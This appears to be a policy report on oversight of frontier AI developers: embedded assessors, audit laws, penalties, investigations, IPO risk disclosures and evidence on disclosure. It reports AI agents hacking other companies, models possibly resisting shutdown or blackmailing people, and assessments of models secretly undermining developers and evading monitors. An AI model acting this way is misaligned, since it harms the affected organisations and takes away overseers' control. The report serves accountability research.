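In October, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said proposals to prevent this included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

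These fears are reasonable, but both measures would make the evaluators less useful. An engineer is less likely to mention a problem when a manager is in the room. And according to Brundage and colleagues, a major advantage of outside auditors is that they can compare companies and notice when one lags behind.

Both companies disputed parts of the report. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. Its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, may count as a new firm. In September, Anthropic had said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators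 could say whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing a company's confidential information without the company's consent.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, and presented the work as part of its commitments under the White House accord that AI companies had signed in September. The terms come from the organisations' own announcements and from accounts of them by journalists and by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

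| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; perhaps a later test of monitoring | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
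| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior; six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's assignment is the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. It will see unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and behavior that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. It will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because findings are unfavorable, and Apollo can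 explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rules on conversations are tighter. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week. If the logs don't record this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumor, but it also makes it harder for employees to warn the public through an assessor without the company's cooperation.

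Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of tests OpenAI already runs, to see how well they capture what models do. This could be very useful, since many of the weaknesses outsiders found in the 2025 model reports were in the tests. The ban on publishing results about internal models will do the most harm in areas outsiders know least about. Transluce and OpenAI plan to continue the work for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions.

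METR had asked for more than OpenAI agreed to. In October, it published a proposal for an *alignment assessment*, a broad survey of how a developer's AI agents misbehave and the worst that could plausibly result. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside the company, and gave Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR will still set its own priorities within the chosen training run and can look at the records of OpenAI's monitors.

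Goodfire's role looks the least like an audit. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even so, an assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

Critics mostly welcomed the assessments but said they were not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and only two seem able to speak to employees. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said he had watched auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. All three researchers had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz,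 OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, which may make their former colleagues more careful about what they tell the new assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Apollo's four-month assessment, with access to training data and internal records, comes close to AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale for the questions it covers. Transluce's six-week assessment will be nearer to AAL-1. But as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow them and forbids it to lie about whether it does, so for now the assessors will give the Attorney General little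 help in enforcing either rule.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require such checks when its yearly audits begin in 2028. Companies will then no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by ending a voluntary arrangement.

In other respects the Illinois system resembles the old one in Gujarat, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. The act bans fees that depend on the result, which prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The company can restrict auditors' notes, which could make their work harder to re-check. It can also redact the report before the state sees it, whereas Brundage and colleagues recommend that an oversight body receive unredacted reports from AAL-3 upward.

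Auditors also need specific commitments to check, since they will learn little about safety by confirming that a company followed a vague framework. Auditors who can say publicly that a promise is too vague to check would put some pressure on companies to write clearer ones.

SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would in its original 2025 version have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, its developer could have used the certificate as a defense. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A person injured by a badly certified model might then have lost in court because of the certificate. The bill's safety benefit would therefore have depended heavily on how willing the Attorney General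 was to withdraw approval from careless certifiers.

The version of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 that the Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to register with the state before carrying out any audit that state law requires, and would let people report auditors for misconduct. That would be a first step toward the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend, a body modeled on the American board that oversees company accountants, with the power to revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Registration alone would not subject any frontier developer to an audit, because SB 53 doesn't require audits.

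## Investigations, penalties and legal limits

An employee or auditor may expose a company's false safety claim. Whether this discourages other companies from lying depends on how likely they are to be caught and how much they would lose.

### When a false statement pays

If a company cares only about money, a false statement doesn't pay when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the company, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the statement. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968.

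Suppose a developer falsely claims to have finished a safety test, launches its model a few weeks early and earns an extra $50 million. The laws' maximum penalties give these results:

| Law | Maximum penalty for one violation | Chance of punishment needed to deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | $3 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
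| EU, AI Act, for a company with a turnover of $47 billion | $1.41 billion | About 3.5% |

In California, a company certain to pay the $1 million maximum for a single violation would still be $49 million better off. That maximum is tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 12 minutes.

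The European fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover looks far more effective, but it is based on the previous financial year, so the maximum lags well behind the revenue of a company growing this fast. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was only $4.6 billion, according to figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed $138 million, so the chance of punishment would have to be above 36 percent to deter the same lie. The European Commission must also keep each fine proportionate to the violation, so it may impose much less than the maximum.

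The EU and California also punish different things. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, or for giving it false or incomplete information in response to a request. Unlike SB 53, those rules contain no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so a false claim in a blog post might break California's law but not the EU's.

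### What else a company can lose

The calculation above assumes one violation and one fine. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat the same false claim in several documents as several violations. If the company in the example had a 25 percent chance of being caught, a court would have to count more than 200 violations, each fined at the maximum, for the penalties to deter it.

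That number is conceivable because California courts have counted violations generously under other laws. The state's consumer protection laws cap penalties at $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for the great many times it had sent out misleading material about its pelvic mesh implants.

A court order can cost a company more than a fine. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for violations of its disclosure rules, but California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. An order that halted 5 percent of those sales for a week would cost the company about $65 million, more than the gain in the example.

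The company might also lose customers, staff and investors. If it had a 20 percent chance of being caught, its total losses would have to exceed $250 million to deter it. Anthropic was worth roughly $2 trillion when it went public, and $250 million is about one eight-thousandth of that. Executives who own a lot of shares would notice even a much smaller fall in market value than a regulator could cause with a fine. But investors might not react to a lie about, say, a test for biological weapons if they didn't expect it to affect sales.

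Raising the fines would strengthen deterrence, but it could also make honest companies say less. Suppose a developer believes a safety claim is true but sees a 2 percent chance of being fined for making it. If the fine would be $1.41 billion, the expected cost of making the claim is about $28 million, so the developer's lawyers may prefer to leave it out. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem. But dishonest companies can also invoke the exception, and the state can often prove bad faith only with internal records.

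### The investigations of 2026

Prosecutors and regulators can demand such records. According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of the month. He is also looking into other security incidents and dangers connected with OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

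A subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

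Cal OES had already concluded that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Bonta takes a wider view of developers' duties, saying they have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. But his investigation began after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public. An attorney general can't subpoena records of an incident he doesn't know about, which is partly why Bonta asked anyone who knew of similar incidents to contact his office.

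By November, Bonta had sued over the attack and dozens of other alleged incidents. The state still has to prove its case.

Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without outside oversight, among other demands. Such an order could hurt OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines. A judge would also have to decide, early in the case and probably with incomplete evidence, how a company should develop a technology that few judges know well.

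The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers across the United States, has also been investigating OpenAI and other developers. Duball wrote on 2 October that the investigation was likely to escalate. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, but it usually can't fine a company for its first deception. It normally obtains an order telling the company what to do, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order.

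The FTC could also help enforce voluntary promises. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to "robust internal controls". Nobody can sue them for breaking the accord itself, but a company that falsely told customers it followed the accord might be liable for deception. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. That would be easier for a claim about protecting customers' data than for one about preventing a pandemic.

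Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand information from a developer without first suspecting a particular violation, so it doesn't have to wait for an incident to become public. It can also fine a company for ignoring its questions, which makes it harder for the company to stay silent.

Private citizens have less power to enforce these laws. Under SB 53, only employees who suffer retaliation can sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Everyone else has to rely on other laws. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they built models they knew could cause catastrophic harm. Plaintiffs in US federal court have to show that a company has injured them or is about to, which is hard before a catastrophe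 happens. If such a case gets far enough, though, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents.

### What investors can demand

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the SEC, the securities regulator, describing its business, finances and risks. If the document contains a materially false statement, or leaves out a fact and so misleads readers, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

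Anthropic published its IPO filing on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November. OpenAI has also filed, but confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's description of its risks with Anthropic's until OpenAI publishes its filing, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

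Anthropic's IPO filing describes risks on 93 of its 335 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also said models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to avoid it. Anthropic added that models that help build their successors might pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic thought its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action" against it.

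The length of this list shows little about how candid the company was. Lawyers encourage companies to mention every risk they can think of, because investors can't easily sue over a risk they read about before buying. SpaceX took 38 pages to list its own risks.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger. He says the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats getting AI systems to do what people intend as a mostly ordinary problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has been blunter. The State of AI quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than people.

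An investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over this difference. Hubinger gave his own estimate, not the company's, and gave it publicly before the filing. The lack of a plan is closer to a fact that investors might want to know, but a court would ask whether the filing as a whole misled them. Anthropic did warn investors that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models.

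Courts are stricter when a company describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company on this basis over a software bug that had exposed users' data. In 2023, the same court allowed investors to sue Facebook over the misuse of its users' data. Anthropic told investors that its models might gain access to other companies' systems. Its models had already broken into three companies, so presenting this only as a future possibility would have been risky. But Anthropic had announced those break-ins in July, which makes it harder for investors to claim that it hid them.

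Investors' claims can run to billions of dollars. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the discovery of a false statement in the filing pushed the price down to $79, the buyers could claim up to $4 a share, or $3.9 billion in total. But the law measures their loss from the offering price, and the shares opened at $111.50, so the price would have to fall by about a quarter from that level before anyone could claim under this rule. Investors can also sue over false statements a company makes after it goes public, but then they must show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true.

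A more basic limitation of securities law is that it protects investors, not the people a model might harm. If a developer skips a test for biological weapons, this matters in court mainly because it could lead to lawsuits, lost sales or new regulation. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Investors who disliked the company's approach to safety couldn't easily change it, because a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The investors could still sell their shares, which might worry the founders.

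### Whether the state can make companies speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. This could threaten disclosure laws, but courts review some disclosure requirements leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Lower courts have applied this standard to requirements with other purposes, such as protecting health.

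A developer challenging SB 53 would argue that its views on catastrophic risk are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Experts disagree about whether such risks exist, and a company must make many debatable judgments to decide which risks are acceptable.

Two decisions from 2024 would help a developer challenge SB 53's reporting requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court ruled against a requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments would have gone to the state in confidence, so a developer could use the ruling to attack SB 53's confidential summaries as well as its public reports.

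California would reply that both laws concerned how companies handled other people's speech. SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product, which makes it closer to a law requiring drug companies to list side effects. Much of the information it requires is factual, such as the date of an incident or whether outside evaluators took part in a test. Each developer also writes its own framework, so the state doesn't tell it what to think about a risk.

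The incident reports should be the easiest to defend in court, because companies have to state a few facts about something that has happened. The risk assessments are more vulnerable, because companies have to judge what might happen. If a court struck down only the risk assessments, the state would still hear about some disasters but would lose much of its advance warning.

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so California could defend a ban on it more easily than SB 53's false-statement rule, which covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk. The Supreme Court has sometimes protected lies outside advertising. In 2012, for example, it struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. A false test result in a system card looks like a claim about a product, but a chief executive's essay saying that fears of AI are exaggerated looks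 more like part of a public debate, and a court would probably be reluctant to let the state punish it.

### Trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a different California disclosure law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. According to Mondaq, the summary must give the data's sources and approximate size, and say whether it contains copyrighted or personal material and how the developer cleaned or modified it.

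xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and so takes its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague for a company to know how much detail it must give. Mondaq described the case as being at an early stage.

The argument about property has some support. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. The claim was much weaker for companies that handed over their data knowing the government might disclose it. AB 2013 covers systems released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed the law, so a developer could argue that it had no warning when it chose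 its training data.

California can answer that it asks only for a "high-level summary". Stating that a model was trained on public websites and licensed books gives a rival little help, but listing the exact datasets and the methods used to filter them might help a lot. The outcome may therefore depend on how much detail the state demands, which xAI says is unclear.

SB 53 is less exposed to xAI's property claim because developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 exempts certain systems, such as those for national security, but Mondaq lists no similar exemption for trade secrets. If xAI won only on its property claim, SB 53 would probably survive. A win on compelled speech would be a greater threat to SB 53, because redaction doesn't help a company that objects to having to write the report.

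### Federal action against state laws

In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress.

A challenger could argue in court that state AI laws interfere with trade between states, which the Constitution puts under the control of Congress. A developer can't easily write one safety framework for California and follow another in Texas, so California's rules affect how it works everywhere. If fifty states wrote different rules, companies would spend a lot of time on paperwork that didn't improve safety.

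*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) strongly supports the states. The Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. It held that a state law is not invalid simply because it changes what businesses do elsewhere. New York and Illinois have also copied much of SB 53, so companies face fewer conflicting rules than opponents of state laws assume.

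Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI and will keep defending California's laws. Even if he wins every case, the lawsuits can weaken deterrence while they are pending. A developer deciding whether to lie will consider the chance that a court strikes down the law before anyone can punish the company. If the developer puts that chance at 30 percent, a 20 percent risk of punishment falls to 14 percent, and the total loss needed to deter the $50 million lie rises from $250 million to about $357 million.

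## Whether disclosure changes behaviour

Penalties and lawsuits may make a company's safety reports more truthful. But truthful reports won't necessarily make the company safer, since people may not read them, or may read them and change nothing.

### How published information can change conduct

In *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2009) examine eight American disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, company accounts and reports on toxic pollution. They describe a successful policy as an "action cycle". A company publishes information, and people use it to make different choices, such as eating at a cleaner restaurant. The company notices it is losing business, works out why, and improves. The cycle breaks if people ignore the information, or if the company can't tell why customers are leaving.

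According to *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007), disclosure works best under six conditions. A lack of information has to be a large part of the problem. People have to agree on how to measure the problem, and someone has to be able to explain the results to the intended readers. Those readers need the will and the ability to act, and the company needs to be able to improve. Finally, it has to be acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

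AI developers know more than anyone else about their models' dangers, and they can reduce many of them, such as by guarding model weights better. But researchers don't agree on how to measure most severe risks, and uneven protection is a serious problem. Fung and colleagues give the example of leaded gasoline. Congress could have required labels showing the lead content and let drivers choose. Legislators banned lead instead, because lead can damage children's nervous systems and they would not accept some communities being more exposed than others. This reasoning applies even more strongly to an engineered pandemic, because if disclosure persuaded four developers to take precautions and a fifth carried on as before, everyone would still be at risk from the fifth company's model.

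### Who would act on AI disclosures

Customers have little reason to act on news of dangers that fall mostly on other people. Business customers care about security, though, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats poor safety grades as a reason to ask questions about a supplier. Yet according to the figures Moran and Mowshowitz give, Anthropic took in more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, even though it announced in July that its models had broken into three companies. Sales might have grown faster without the announcement, but any customers who left were too few to show in these figures.

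Investors can punish a company quickly by selling its shares. Anthropic's IPO filing contained 93 pages on risks, but its shares opened about a third above the offering price. Investors may have expected the profits to outweigh the part of the risk they would bear themselves.

An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to study incident reports and charge careless developers more. But policies have limits. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million pays no more for a $100 billion disaster than for a $1 billion one. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate premiums.

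Journalists can tell the people a company depends on, such as its staff, about its conduct. After they reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from them. Legislators usually respond more slowly, though a company may improve its conduct early to prevent a new law.

Rival developers may be the most attentive readers of disclosures, because they understand the technical details and often have the same weaknesses. Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack, which is the clearest case so far of disclosure changing what a developer did. Rivals can also respond by relaxing their own precautions, as the clause on competitors in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may allow.

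### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, the best-known evidence that disclosure protects people came from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades, based on hygiene inspections, to post in their windows. Economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent afterward, customers began to favor cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

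To estimate the effect on illness, the study compared the change in admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. For example, if admissions had fallen by 30 percent in Los Angeles and 10 percent elsewhere, it would have attributed the difference to grading. The study also used other digestive illnesses, which dirty kitchens don't cause, as a second comparison. The method works only if foodborne illness in Los Angeles would have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state without grading.

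Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found good reason to doubt that hygiene grading had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles. The study that first reported this effect used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading started. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, where grading policy had not changed, they found almost the same apparent effect. After they corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

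In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion, but reported that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Grading might have made restaurants in neighboring counties cleaner too, for instance through chains that operated in both places, which would hide its benefit. But a regional outbreak that was dying out would produce the same pattern, so the effect on illness is unproven. Ho and colleagues did not dispute the findings about inspection scores and customers.

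By then the disputed result had influenced policy around the world. Nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades since 2003, and officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61 percent of the debates Ho and colleagues identified.

A project in San Francisco provides further evidence that customers and restaurants respond to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by another 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to get a second one. But these customers saw a simple score about a danger to themselves while they were choosing where to eat, whereas a company choosing AI software has to read a long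 system card to learn about dangers that mostly threaten other people.

Even simple grades can mislead. Ho's earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge*, covered more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions. It concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources.

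### Better numbers without better conduct

Disclosure has had mixed results in other fields. Ho and colleagues cite research showing that nursing home ratings led patients to choose better homes, but only to a minimal extent. They also cite a 2003 study which concluded that heart surgery report cards did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest people. AI developers face a similar temptation, because a model looks safer if they make little effort to draw out its dangerous abilities.

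The US Toxics Release Inventory shows how hard it is to tell a real improvement from an apparent one. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The inventory doesn't require them to release less, yet between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals tracked throughout that period fell by almost half. Supporters of disclosure often credit the publicity for this decline.

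But the factories reported their own figures, which were often estimates, and other pollution laws became stricter over the same period. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show drops as large as those the factories reported. Fung and colleagues point out that nobody systematically audits the reports, so nobody knows how accurate they are. The inventory also lacks a simple measure that accounts for how toxic each chemical is and how many people are exposed to it. Some of the fall was probably real, but nobody has established how much of it disclosure caused. The summaries that AI developers send to California have the same weakness, because the companies write them and no one audits them.

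### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Bommasani and colleagues draw on two industries that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only one line on each packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against stronger warnings and also opposed a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on packets. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence. In 1998, the four largest companies agreed to a settlement with state and territory attorneys general that would cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

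Exxon's researchers projected future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have helped policymakers respond better.

The tobacco and Exxon cases show that companies will hide dangers, but they are weaker evidence that disclosure would have changed what happened. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and Exxon's climate projections agreed with those of academics, so governments could have acted on public science. The internal documents mattered largely because they proved what the companies had known, which helped plaintiffs.

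Disclosure is more valuable in AI than in the tobacco and oil industries. Outside scientists could study smokers and the atmosphere without the companies' permission, but they can't study an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Bommasani and colleagues add that they aren't suggesting AI developers share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They also say that transparency alone is insufficient, because a company can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available.

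### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They argue that it demands too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to work out what people need to know, companies have to explain it clearly, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and use it well. Each new disclosure also leaves people with less attention for the others. Most people give up, for example by clicking "I agree" without reading a long page of terms. Lawmakers keep passing such rules because they cost the government little and attract less opposition than telling companies what to do.

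This criticism is strongest for documents aimed at consumers, and a safety framework is not one of them. A few specialists can read it on everyone else's behalf, as the Midas Project did when it compared the release of GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework. Fung and colleagues also see an important role for such intermediaries. They are more hopeful about disclosure than Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but still consider fines and rigorous enforcement essential and think disclosure should complement other regulation.

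Disclosure might also work when almost nobody reads it. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman reviewed the research in 2014 and found little data showing that disclosure policies work. But they concluded that disclosure often changes the discloser's behavior more than the recipient's, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. An executive who has to state publicly that every promised test took place may check beforehand and find that one did not. SB 53 may have this effect on AI developers, but no public evidence yet shows that it does.

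### Promises to the White House

Sixteen AI companies have signed the voluntary commitments the White House introduced in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff handle its model weights. They looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where they found enough evidence.

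The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail can make them less effective. Some high scores are also weak evidence of what companies did. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. The commitments were also so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers.

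Wang and colleagues did not measure what the companies had done before they signed, so the scores can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House commitments may partly have described what those companies were already doing.

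### Scores for transparency

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a broader scorecard. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about the data, labor and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers have since published two more editions, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and a third by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

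| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers, from public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies, in reports for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

Part of the rise in 2024 was real. Companies assessed in both years disclosed new information on almost 17 of the 100 questions on average. They did so in reports that the researchers had requested, so the index very probably caused much of the improvement. This is good evidence that a scorecard can make companies disclose more, but not that they became safer or cleaner, since a company can publish its energy use without reducing it.

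The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 questions and altered 36, making several stricter. They added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which scored only 14 each, and half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. These changes could have lowered the average without any company becoming more secretive. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Only nine questions stayed the same, too few to show how much of the 17-point fall came from companies disclosing less.

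The total score is also a weak measure of how a company handles catastrophic risk. IBM came first with 95 points. OpenAI and Anthropic each got at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing how they built their models. Those points mainly concern data and computing power, which matter for copyright and energy policy, but a developer could answer every question about its training data and still protect its model weights poorly.

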